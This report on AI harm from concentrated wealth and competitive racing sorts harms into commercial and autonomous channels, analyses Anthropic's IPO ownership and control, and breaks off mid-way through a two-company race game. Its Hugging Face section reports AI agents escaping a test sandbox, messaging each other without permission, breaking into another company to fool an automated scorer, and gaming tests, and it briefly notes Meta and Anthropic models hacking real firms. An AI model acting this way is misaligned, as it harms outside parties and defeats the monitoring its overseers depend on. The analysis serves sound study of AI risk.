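# Harm from AI through concentrated wealth and commercial pressure

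## The argument, and how to tell it from fear of AI acting on its own

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now write software, deal with customers and carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. The best-known warnings about them concern loss of control, in which a system comes to pursue something that nobody in charge wanted and people cannot stop it. Other warnings concern AI that works as its owners wish. On this view, the technology makes a few owners very rich, the hope of such wealth pushes companies to move faster than is safe, and people who had no say are harmed. In 2026 a public dispute broke out over which danger is greater.

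The same few companies are at the centre of both. Frontier companies, which build the most capable AI models, include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and its rival Anthropic. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing*, described those two and the rocket company SpaceX as preparing to sell shares to the public that year at a combined valuation of around four trillion dollars. That valuation gives an idea of how large investors think the gains could be, but it doesn't show who will end up with the money or whether their having it will leave anyone else worse off.

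In the *commercial channel*, AI does harm through the wealth it concentrates and the competition it provokes, even when every system does as its owner asks. In the *autonomous channel*, AI does harm by pursuing aims or taking actions that no person in charge wanted, usually because of *misalignment*, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. One event can involve both channels, as when a company rushes to release a system that then does something nobody asked for. Most of the difficulty in judging the commercial argument comes from such events, because each side can cite them as evidence.

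### The four links

The commercial argument is a chain:

1. AI makes a few owners very rich.
2. The prize, and the investors who have paid for a chance at it, press companies to hurry.
3. AI removes practical limits on what a hurried company can do.
4. The costs fall on other people, as lost prosperity or lost security.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) mentions two mechanisms that could produce the first link. AI may bring increasing returns to scale, which favour big companies, because a model costs a great deal to train and very little to copy, so the company with the most customers has the lowest training cost per customer. AI may also make it attractive to replace workers with machines, so that income once paid as wages becomes profit. Most people own one valuable asset, their ability to work, which has always put some limit on how unequal incomes can get. If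 AI makes that ability worth much less, incomes can become more unequal.

Someone can accept all of this and still see no harm in it. A much richer economy could leave nearly everyone better off in absolute terms, and voters who keep their political power can tax the winners. So the first link causes harm only under some further condition, for instance if the wealth also buys influence over the rules or triggers the second link.

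The second link depends on a *race*, which from here on means competition in which being first pays so well that each company gives up some safety for speed. In many markets competition doesn't have this effect, because customers abandon products that fail them and companies known for reliability can charge more. A market becomes a race when the reward for coming first is much larger than the reward for coming second, and accidents harm the company less than they harm everyone else. Each company's efforts to win also lower the others' chances, so together they put more into winning than is good for them as a group.

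Investors are a separate source of pressure, since a company with no close rival may still owe its shareholders growth. The Conversation's *To understand the risks posed by AI, follow the money* (2024) argues that this kind of risk is easier to foresee than most technological risks, because it comes from a company's incentive to profit from a model in ways that run against society's interest. The article calls that conflict between company and society "misalignment." The usage is reasonable, but this report uses the word only for AI systems, to avoid confusion with the technical sense.

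The third link is the one most specific to AI. A *practical limit* is something other than law that restrains a business, such as cost, scarce skill, slowness or the need for willing staff. A firm that wanted to mislead a million customers one at a time once needed many salespeople, some of whom would have refused or talked to a journalist. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe the general mechanism when they discuss deliberate misuse, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. With AI, they write, one motivated actor could do what used to take teams of experts and large resources. The commercial argument applies the same reasoning to companies. This step is weaker than it looks, because a large company could already afford the experts, though it could not always get their consent or silence.

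The fourth link is the *externality*, a harm that falls on people who had no part in the decision that caused it. Without externalities the chain would mostly correct itself, because a company that paid in full for every accident would have its own reasons to slow down, whatever its rivals did. The harm may be lost prosperity (lower wages, worse goods at higher prices) or lost security, as when a system released too early helps an attacker or does damage itself.

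Each link needs its own evidence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that, in a chain ending in human extinction, support for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. The same applies to chains that end in milder harm. Proof that AI has made a few people very rich, for example, would not show whether they cut corners.

The links also differ in how new they are. Companies have rushed and harmed outsiders for as long as industry has existed, and governments have long experience with both problems. AI would add larger rewards and remove practical limits. If both of these changes turned out to be modest, the remaining problem would be a fairly ordinary one of product safety and competition law.

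### Where the argument came from

In 2019, people who studied AI risk mostly sorted it into misuse, where someone uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe, two political scientists, objected that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes the incentives of everyone around it and how existing incentives shape the technology.

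Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate this with the European railway system before the First World War. On one well-known reading, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilising their armies, which helped cause and widen the war. Historians still argue over how much the railways mattered, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe admit, but the example shows how a technology could do great harm without malfunctioning or being misused.

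Their second example, which is closer to the subject of this report, is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the death an accident in the technical sense. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off, so better vision software would not have saved the victim. The engineers had done this because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars. They also felt they had to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

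A month later, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano published *What failure looks like* (2019), an essay that rejects the picture of one malicious machine taking its makers by surprise. Christiano describes a failure in two parts. In the first, machine learning makes society much better at getting whatever it can measure, which leads to a slow-rolling catastrophe. Suppose a company can measure sales and complaints but not whether customers are better off. More powerful optimisation then improves sales and complaint figures whether or not customers benefit. In the second part, training produces systems whose behaviour expands their own influence, and these systems eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

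The second story is clearly about AI acting on its own. The first is harder to classify. Readers often took it to be about narrow tools with no aims of their own, in which case it would not require an autonomous system, but Christiano has said he did not intend that reading. It is safer to treat the first story as related to the commercial argument than as a statement of it.

Other writers then identified dangers that would remain even if AI never became an agent, a system that forms plans and acts on them. A small elite could gain an unprecedented share of power and keep it with far fewer helpers than past rulers needed. AI could make war between great powers more likely, and automated persuasion could damage elections. All of this could happen even if AI were only an obedient tool, and the worry about elites is close to the first link of the commercial chain. The usual objection to that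 worry is that economic inequality, within a working democracy and the rule of law, has not stopped moral and social progress before. Those who raise this objection conclude that the danger is unaccountable political power, and that inequality matters mainly because it can lead to such power.

Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, added competing automated firms to the argument in 2021. In the scenario known as the production web, companies hand more and more of their management and production to AI because rivals that do so grow faster. The automated companies trade increasingly with one another, and over time they use up or spoil things that people need to live. Critch calls this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning one that leads to the same result whichever companies or machines take part. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* treats the concept as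 essentially the same as one of its own ideas about structural risk.

Critch's scenario requires AI systems that run on their own for long periods, but none of them has to defy anyone. Each company's AI can do what the owners asked, which was to keep the company growing. "Autonomous" can mean either working without supervision or acting against the wishes of those in charge, and the two are easy to confuse. A harm belongs in the autonomous channel only if the AI is autonomous in the second sense.

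Later writers have kept the divisions while acknowledging that they are not clear-cut. Grey and Segerie separate misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, then list competitive pressure and corporate indifference as amplifiers that make all three worse. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish autonomous misalignment, harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment because these can have different causes and may not respond to the same safeguards. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* warns that the category will have vague boundaries if "structural" just means that incentives mattered a great deal. The warning is fair, because incentives matter to some degree in almost everything a company does. A useful test is therefore whether the harm would have happened without them.

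### Two questions for sorting cases

The test consists of two questions about an actual or predicted harm. Would the harm have happened if the system had obeyed perfectly? Would it have happened if the company had faced no rival and no investor?

| If the system had obeyed perfectly | If the company had faced no rival and no investor | Channel | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm still happens | No harm | Commercial | Under pressure for growth, a company has an obedient model mislead its customers |
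| No harm | Harm still happens | Autonomous | An unhurried laboratory tests a model with care, and it breaks out anyway |
| No harm | No harm | Both | A company rushes out a misaligned model to beat a rival |
| Harm still happens | Harm still happens | Usually neither | A criminal uses an obedient model to commit fraud |

Both questions must be made more precise to be useful. "Obeyed" must mean that the system did what its developers or users intended. If it meant following an instruction literally, or earning the reward given in training, then much misalignment would count as obedience. Grey and Segerie even describe misalignment as what occurs when systems work exactly as programmed but pursue goals that conflict with what people wanted.

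The second question fails if it is taken too literally. Frontier companies could not have paid for their models without investors, so almost no AI harm would have happened without investors. The question would then classify almost every harm as commercial, and would not help tell commercial harms apart from others. It works only if we imagine the same company with the same model and the same abilities, but with no competitors to beat and nobody demanding a return.

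Even then, cases in the bottom row of the table need a further check. Suppose that an owner whom AI has already made enormously rich, with no rival left and no outside shareholders, uses obedient systems to buy up newspapers and politicians. The harm remains after both changes, but it belongs to the commercial channel by definition because it comes directly from concentrated wealth. The second question misses this case because it detects only pressure, and this owner is no longer under any. The analyst therefore also has to ask whether the owner could have done the same without the fortune that AI brought.

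### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. AI agents running on those models got out of their closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets online. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI didn't learn of its part in the attack until about a week later. OpenAI asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the key days. They found 1,200 agents that had exchanged messages without permission, 700 of which later joined the attack. The agents had already worked out how to produce answers to the test without solving the problems properly. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it.

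The evidence on the first question is strong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the episode as a case of AI agents taking "dangerous actions that no human directed". OpenAI has an interest in how people see the episode, but this description hardly flatters the company, and the agents' own records support it. Some agents noted that the attack was arguably unauthorised and carried on, while others refused to take part. An agent that did what its developers intended would have stayed inside the test, so the breach is a case of AI acting on its own.

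Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, disputes the word "rogue". In *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, Marcus (2026) says that the agents "actually do what they are programmed to do". He is partly right. OpenAI found that training had reinforced similar kinds of cheating in the model mainly responsible, and that this may have made the model more likely to cheat in the test. Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack* likewise describes an agent that pursued its objective far beyond what the researchers intended, which sounds more like overzealousness than rebellion. But a developer can reward behaviour without wanting it. Marcus makes a strong point about who should answer for the breach, but he doesn't show that the agents were doing what OpenAI wanted.

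Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents. If the people who wrote it urged the agents to succeed by any means, they would bear more of the blame. But the prompt is very unlikely to show that OpenAI intended an attack on another company.

The second question is much less settled. The best evidence for commercial pressure is The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). The newspaper's reporters saw emails in which two employees told top executives, months before the breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The workers also said that the company brought in no further security measures, according to the passage Marcus reproduces from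 the article.

That warning was about monitoring, which is what failed. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it was not running that software on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it wraps around the public ChatGPT could cut the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. So the company had the means to prevent the break-in, and its own people had asked for more monitoring.

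None of this proves that a company without rivals would have acted differently. Monopolies also have release dates, and managers in many organisations dismiss warnings for reasons unrelated to competition. OpenAI gives another reason for the missing safeguards, which is that full safeguards would have interfered with tests meant to find out what the models could do. That explains why the company loosened the controls on the models, but it does much less to explain why nobody was watching them.

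OpenAI's conduct after the breach is mixed evidence about competitive pressure. The company halted some of its training, at what it called significant cost and delay, so competition had not made slowing down impossible. But it slowed down after a public embarrassment, and outside researchers quoted in eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* doubted that one company's restraint would change much while the race continued. The breach is best recorded as "no harm" under the first question and "unknown, but pressure probably contributed" under the second.

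### An obedient model that deceives customers

In the second case, a company sells a financial product that suits few of its customers. It tells its AI sales assistant to play down the fees and press anyone who hesitates, and the assistant does so. Researchers have staged sales of this sort in experiments. Customers lose money because the assistant follows its instructions, not because it acts on its own, so perfect obedience does not protect them.

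The case belongs to the commercial channel if the company gave the order because of commercial pressure, such as a rival taking its customers or investors expecting another quarter of growth. Removing that pressure would remove the harm. If the owner is dishonest and would have cheated in any market, the case belongs in the bottom row, as ordinary misuse.

Researchers writing in The Conversation studied Amazon's product search, which uses an older kind of algorithm and puts paid advertisements near the top, where shoppers have learned to trust the results. The most-clicked sponsored products were on average 17% more expensive than the alternatives and ranked 33% lower by Amazon's own measures of quality, price and popularity. The algorithm was doing what the company wanted. Amazon disagreed with several of the conclusions. It said that the research overstated limited data and that Amazon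 clearly marks every advertisement as sponsored.

If the researchers are right, investors and rivals had opposite effects on Amazon. The researchers trace the change to the need for wider profit margins as growth slowed, which is pressure from investors. They say Amazon could get away with it because of its market power, meaning it had too little competition. Removing the investors might have spared shoppers, but removing the remaining rivals would have left them worse off. The second question groups rivals and investors for convenience, but an analyst should consider them separately in a case like this one.

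There are now similar worries about AI products themselves. KFGO reported that a researcher had left OpenAI after two years over the company's advertising plans for ChatGPT, citing "a potential for manipulating users". This warning is a prediction about incentives, not evidence that ChatGPT has manipulated anyone to please an advertiser.

### A rushed release of a misaligned model

In the third case, a company has trained a model with a hidden fault. For example, the model ignores its access limits during certain long tasks. Two more months of testing would have revealed the fault, but a rival is about to announce a competing product, so the company releases the model early and it damages a customer's systems.

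The rush in the imagined case is realistic. In 2024, members of OpenAI's safety team felt pressed to hurry through a new set of tests for catastrophic harm so that the company could launch GPT-4 Omni, a new model for ChatGPT, on schedule in May, three people told reporters for an article carried by the Sun Journal. Before that testing began, the company had already invited staff to a party to celebrate the product. The imagined case adds a fault that the testing would have caught.

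The harm required both a faulty model and an early release. An obedient model released too early would have hurt nobody, and the company would not have released the faulty model if it had finished its tests. The answer to each question is therefore "no harm", and the case belongs fully to both channels. Calling it 60% commercial and 40% autonomous makes no sense, as an example with invented numbers shows.

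Suppose that one new model in ten has a dangerous fault. Full testing misses the fault 20% of the time and rushed testing misses it 60% of the time. The chance of releasing a dangerous model is then

- 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% with full testing, and
- 0.10 × 0.60 = 6% with rushed testing.

Perfect alignment would remove all six percentage points of risk from the rushed release, and removing the pressure would remove four. These reductions add up to ten points, more than the total risk, because they overlap. Adding up AI harms by channel would therefore count the overlapping cases twice, and assigning each harm a single cause to avoid this would undercount one of the channels. In practice, the race may also raise the one-in-ten figure, if a company in a hurry spends less effort on alignment.

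The overlap is somewhat reassuring for anyone choosing remedies, because either better alignment or less hurry would have prevented the harm in the story. But the two remedies are not equal, since two of the six points remain even when nobody is rushing.

### Where the test fails

The first question does not help when nobody can establish what the people in charge intended, as in another episode from the summer of 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, told one of its models to hack a fictitious company in an internal test, and that the model broke into a real company whose website used the same name. According to Meta, a contractor called Irregular had mistakenly given the model internet access. Anthropic blamed the same misconfiguration for three cases in which its own models hacked outside companies.

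Whether Meta's model obeyed depends on what it knew about its target. It attacked a company with the right name, as instructed, but it also did something nobody at Meta wanted. If the model could not have known that the target was real, it seems better described as an obedient tool in a badly built test, and the failure was human. If it noticed signs that the target was real and continued anyway, the case would look much more like the Hugging Face breach. We would need the model's records to tell which happened, and without them it is better to leave the first column blank.

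The second question more often cannot be answered, because every frontier company has rivals and investors, which leaves no company without them for comparison. Internal messages like those The New York Times obtained help, since they record the reasons executives gave at the time. But such messages are rare, and they reach the public through people with a grievance or a cause. An executive who writes that a release must be "on time" also seldom says who set the deadline.

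Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that in many situations, a change in one party's behaviour would barely change the level of risk. If OpenAI had held back a dangerous model, another company might have released a similar one a few months later. An analyst who asked the second question about OpenAI alone would then answer "no harm", even though another company would have caused the harm anyway. This hardly matters for a single past incident, since Hugging Face suffered a particular breach by a particular company's agents. It matters a lot for a forecast, so there the analyst should imagine removing the pressure from every company at once and ask whether the harm would still happen.

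## Measuring how concentrated AI wealth is

The commercial argument starts from the claim that AI makes a few owners very rich. Whether that is true depends a good deal on what one counts. Four things are worth measuring separately:

- *Income*: who earns the revenue from AI.
- *Ownership*: who holds the shares, and with them a claim on future profit.
- *Control*: who holds the votes that choose directors.
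- *Dependence*: who supplies the chips, data centres and models that others need.

If ten million small savers owned a monopoly, the market's income would be concentrated in one company, but ownership of that company would be widely spread. If a founder sells most of a company's shares but keeps voting control, ownership is spread out while control remains concentrated.

### Who earns the revenue

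Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each seller's percentage share and add up the squares. A monopoly gives 100² = 10,000, and ten equal sellers give 10 × 10² = 1,000. American competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

In Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a report on how businesses use AI, the venture capital firm estimates that they now spend $177 billion a year on it. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, gives the firm's breakdown. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google take 69% of the total, up from 50% a year earlier. In the narrower market for language models that businesses call from their own software, Anthropic has 55%, OpenAI 31% and Google 9%. The index for that market is

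- 55² + 31² + 9² = 4,067 in 2026, and
- 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770 in 2025.

The smaller sellers would add at most 25 points to the first figure and 144 to the second. By this measure, the market was already highly concentrated and became much more so within a year.

Menlo owns part of Anthropic, the company that does best in its own survey, so a second survey is useful. Marshall (2026), in *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*, reports on 162 businesses that named their main platform for running AI agents. Of these, 33% named OpenAI, 24% Google and only 11% Anthropic. These shares give an index between about 1,770 and 2,400, depending on how the other sellers divide the rest.

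The two surveys cover different products and use different units. Menlo counts dollars, so one very large customer can outweigh hundreds of small ones, while Marshall counts each business once. Menlo's method is better for judging who is getting rich, and Marshall's for judging how many customers rely on a supplier.

A third measure counts tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, went from 11% to 19% of the tokens that American businesses used in the year to September 2026. 岳 reports that their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% over the same period because their prices dropped so far.

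None of these figures measures profit. In *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026), an Oxford professor says Anthropic has only just begun to make an operating profit, on thin margins. Much of what customers pay goes to the companies that supply computing power.

### Who owns the shares

A company's valuation is its share price multiplied by its number of shares, and people can reasonably disagree about which shares to count. Some count only existing shares, while others use a "fully diluted" count, which adds shares the company may have to issue later, for example when employees use their stock options.

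Valuations of the same company can vary widely depending on which shares are counted. Before its listing, Anthropic proposed a price of $70 to $78 a share, and *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found valuations from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion in the same day's headlines. The filing supported all of them. Cameron reports that the company was briefly worth over $2 trillion on its first day of trading and $1.27 trillion by the close. The shares opened at $111.50 and closed at $97.17, a fall of about 13%, which is much smaller than the drop in valuation, so the two valuations almost certainly rest on different share counts.

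With that caution, the frontier companies are all worth more than a trillion dollars. OpenAI's latest reported valuation is $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Anthropic's IPO valued it at about $1.5 trillion, and SpaceX was worth $1.77 trillion when it listed in June, though that figure includes rockets and satellites (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn*). OpenAI had wanted a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion in September, but lowered its target when investors showed less interest than it expected (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

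### Anthropic's listing, worked through

Anthropic is the best case to study because it had to publish its ownership in detail when it listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange in November 2026. Anthropic (2026) announced an offering of 980 million shares at $83 each:

980,000,000 × $83 = $81.34 billion

The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) describes the IPO as the largest stock-market debut on record. Buyers paid $81.34 billion at a $1.5 trillion valuation, so they got about 5.4% of the company.

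The $1.5 trillion is a fully diluted figure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*, puts Amazon's stake at 1.94 billion shares, or 14.6% of the company. That implies about 13.3 billion existing shares, worth about $1.1 trillion at $83 each. On this count, the buyers got 7.4% of the company.

The banks that ran the sale then used their option to buy more shares. When the sale closed, Anthropic (2026) reported a final total of 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, plus $26 billion of shares it sold privately to seven technology companies.

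Most of the wealth in Anthropic belongs to people and companies that were involved before its IPO. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, values the seven founders' holdings at about $20 billion each, or $142 billion together, and Amazon and Google's combined holdings at $316 billion. Cameron puts employees' shares and options at close to $250 billion at the offer price, which is more than the founders' total but less than the two companies'. Cameron also cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees have gains above $10 million and 600 early employees have gains above $100 million.

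These are mostly paper fortunes. Each founder sold about $280 million of shares in the offering, a little over 1% of what each holds. Amazon and Google also have millions of shareholders, so some of the companies' gain belongs indirectly to ordinary savers.

Votes follow a completely different pattern. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that it filed with the American securities regulator, sets out five classes of stock:

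| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the founders and others | Yes | Share 49.9% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes, the same as A | None, except where the law requires |
| F (one share) | A company belonging to the seven founders | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects most of the directors |
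| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

The general vote elects three of Anthropic's seven directors (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*), and the founders' single share is enough to decide all three. The trust elects the other four. Anthropic created the trust to help it behave as a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They choose their own successors, and in November they filled four of their five places.

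Eleven people hold the decisive votes over Anthropic, a company worth more than a trillion dollars. Seven of them are its founders, who together own about an eighth of its existing shares. The other four are not supposed to gain anything from its profits. Amazon owns more of the company than all the founders combined but cannot vote for directors.

The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares. The pledges are voluntary, but if the founders honor them, each will be left with around $4 billion at the price Quiroz-Gutierrez uses. This would make ownership less concentrated without changing who has control. Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still have a say over the founders' share, which disappears only when fewer than three founders remain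 in the company that holds it.

Many companies outside AI also separate voting power from financial stakes. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter's finding that 41% of American listings in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. The trust is much more unusual. On paper it can outvote the founders on the board, so neither the richest holders nor the founders fully control the company. It is unknown how the trustees would act in a serious dispute with the founders, since they might not use their right to elect directors to choose people willing to resist.

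### Who depends on whom

Amazon and Google have no votes at Anthropic, but they have leverage over it in other ways. They rent it computing power, sell its models to their cloud customers and compete with it. Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033 and Amazon at least $110 billion by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. In a passage Lichtenberg quotes, Anthropic warns that these partners may put their own computing needs first.

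Anthropic's other suppliers are in a similar position. Broadcom sells it equipment, offers to lend it money for the rent, and in November bought about $1 billion of its shares. Zinner puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) gives a figure of $417 billion for future leases alone. Zinner also notes that the suppliers' contractual rights don't prove that any supplier has used them to pressure the company.

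Cloud providers also depend on the AI companies they supply. Amazon booked $62.9 billion of gains on private investments in nine months, mostly from Anthropic, and a cloud provider that has built data centres for one very large customer cannot easily drop it.

The wider supply chain is at least as concentrated. Amazon had 29% of the world market for cloud infrastructure in the third quarter of 2025, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Synergy Research Group, a market research firm. The chip industry is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train advanced AI, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes all of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs to make them. An index of who sells AI models doesn't cover these companies, although a decision by any of them could delay every frontier company at once.

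### How concentration could continue

Returns to scale are the most visible of three mechanisms that could make AI wealth more concentrated over time. Few companies can promise $900 billion to suppliers, and those that can may get the best models and the most customers, and therefore the money for the next round of spending. A partner at Menlo told a newspaper that the leaders have a huge advantage because frontier models are hard to build, but that no lead is permanent.

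The second mechanism is reinvestment. Suppose an owner earns 10% a year on a fortune and reinvests nine-tenths of the earnings, so the fortune grows by 9% a year. If total wealth in the economy grows by 5% a year, the owner's share doubles in about 18.5 years. This can happen without anything dishonest or even unusual, as long as the owner keeps earning a higher return than others and spends little of it.

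In the past this process tended to slow itself down. As machines and buildings accumulate, each additional one is worth less unless there are people to use it, so returns fall and wages rise. The third mechanism, capital replacing labour, could weaken that brake. A standard model of the economy gives

capital income ÷ labour income = c × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

where K/L is the amount of capital per worker, c is a constant, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily machines can take the place of people. Suppose workers start with 60% of national income and capital per worker then quadruples. If σ is 0.5, the workers' share rises to about 86%. If σ is 2, it falls to about 43%. Wages can still go up in the second case, because the total is larger. Most estimates from past data put σ below 1, and the question is whether AI will push it well above.

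The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel take this reasoning to its limit in *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025). The French economist Thomas Piketty argued that, without strong redistribution, inequality grows over generations because the rich save more and earn better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was probably wrong about the past, since capital needed workers, but will probably be right once AI and robots can do all the work. More capital would then no longer raise wages or reduce its own return, and almost all income would go to owners. Wars and spendthrift heirs used to break up great fortunes, but a more stable world might have fewer of both. Nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest when the change came, or to their descendants. They conclude that only a global, steeply progressive tax on capital could prevent this, unless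 the rich become far more generous than they have ever been.

They also worry that small savers miss the best returns because AI companies stay private for so long. Anthropic's rise in value supports this concern. Investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, and its value had risen roughly twentyfold by the time the public could buy shares.

Critics have raised several objections to the essay. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that people care about other people and will invent new work for one another even if machines can make everything else. This objection is serious because if people always spend, say, a third of their income on things they want a human to do, workers will always get about a third of total income, however good the machines are. But nobody knows what that fraction would be, and many of the customers would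 be the same few owners.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Dos Capital* (2026) that Trammell and Patel's essay assumes humans will stay in control of AI and keep their property while AI does all of the work. If that assumption fails, how shares are distributed hardly matters, and the danger falls under the autonomous channel or politics. Trammell and Patel were asking what happens if things otherwise go well, so the objection doesn't refute them, but it does limit how reliable a forecast about the next century can be.

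Others doubt that owners of capital in general would benefit. Energy, land and permission to build might become scarce, and then the people who hold them would collect the gains instead of the AI companies, with little going back to workers.

The essay's conclusion is also about a fully automated economy, whereas today's AI companies still depend on skilled people. Anthropic's employees hold more of the company than its founders do, because it badly needed their scarce skills. For the next few years, the existing distribution of wealth may matter more than the distribution under full automation. Krugman (2026), in *AI in an Age of Oligarchy*, argues that AI would have done much less damage in the America of the 1950s or 1960s, when taxes were steeply progressive and antitrust policy was robust. On this view, AI magnifies an inequality that policy helped to create.

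### Forces pulling the other way

A given level of AI ability gets ten to thirteen times cheaper every year, according to estimates collected in *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026). If a model is a commodity that several companies can supply, competition should push its price down to what it costs to run, and the wealth should go to customers. Open-weight models add to this pressure because they trail the best closed models by only months. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that ranked second among the 105 that the research group Epoch AI was tracking, and Nvidia lost $589 billion of market value in a day.

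Nicolas accepts all of this and still expects the leading companies to do well, because customers pay for whichever model is best and the leaders keep releasing better ones. Menlo's figures fit that view so far. Cheap AI has spread use much more widely than revenue. Open models cost businesses an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed models about $0.70, yet closed models receive 96% of the revenue.

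Users may gain a great deal from AI that never appears in any company's revenue. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, with the rest going mostly to consumers. If AI follows the same pattern, the value of even a trillion-dollar company would be small compared with the total benefit. The pattern may not hold for AI, because Nordhaus averaged over many industries in which rivals could copy an invention fairly easily. Large benefits for users can also coexist with highly concentrated control, because a billion people who each save a few hundred dollars do not gain votes or influence.

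Share ownership also extends beyond billionaires. About 58% of American families owned some stock in 2022, often through retirement accounts, according to the Federal Reserve. Now that Anthropic has listed, pension and index funds can buy its shares. But the richest tenth of American households own close to nine-tenths of all household-owned stock, so most of any gain still goes to them. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors. That is at most $16 billion, or about 1% of the fully diluted company.

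### Readings to watch

Each of the four measures can be checked every year, though no single number is enough to tell whether AI wealth is becoming more concentrated. A broader measure, the *labour share*, is also useful. It is the part of national income paid to employees rather than to owners of capital, and it would fall if capital were replacing labour on a large scale.

| Measure | Reading in late 2026 | Concentration is rising if | Concentration is falling if |
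|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Three companies take 69% of business spending on AI | Their share keeps growing | Open models' share of spending climbs well above 4% |
| Ownership | Amazon and Google hold 28% of Anthropic | Amazon converts all its loan notes into shares, which would take it to 23.6% alone | Founders carry out their pledges, and pension funds buy in |
| Control | One founders' share carries 50.1% of Anthropic's general votes | Other frontier companies list with similar shares and no independent trust | Founders' shares lapse, or outside holders gain votes |
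| Dependence | 44% of Anthropic's revenue comes through three rivals' marketplaces | That percentage rises, or a supplier uses its contracts to steer a customer | Frontier companies sell directly and buy chips from more makers |

Anthropic must now publish accounts every quarter, so the entries in its row will be easy to update. OpenAI has moved its listing to the first half of 2027, and until then outsiders will know much less about who owns and controls it than about Anthropic.

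## Modelling when competition makes companies take more risk

A trillion-dollar prize makes companies careless only under some conditions. Economists study those conditions using games, which are small mathematical models where each player does what serves it best given what the others do. A game can't show how companies actually behave, but its assumptions are explicit, so anyone can change them and see how the result changes.

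### A game with two companies

In this example, which uses invented numbers, two companies compete for a prize worth 100, and each can be careful or reckless. If a disaster occurs, each company loses 50, whichever caused it, and neither collects the prize.

- If both are careful, they have equal odds of winning and the chance of disaster is 2%.
- If one is reckless, it wins 80% of the time and the chance of disaster is 10%.
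- If both are reckless, the odds are equal again and the chance of disaster is 18%.

A company's expected payoff is the chance of no disaster, times its chance of winning, times 100, minus the chance of disaster times 50:

- Both careful: 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 50 = 48 each
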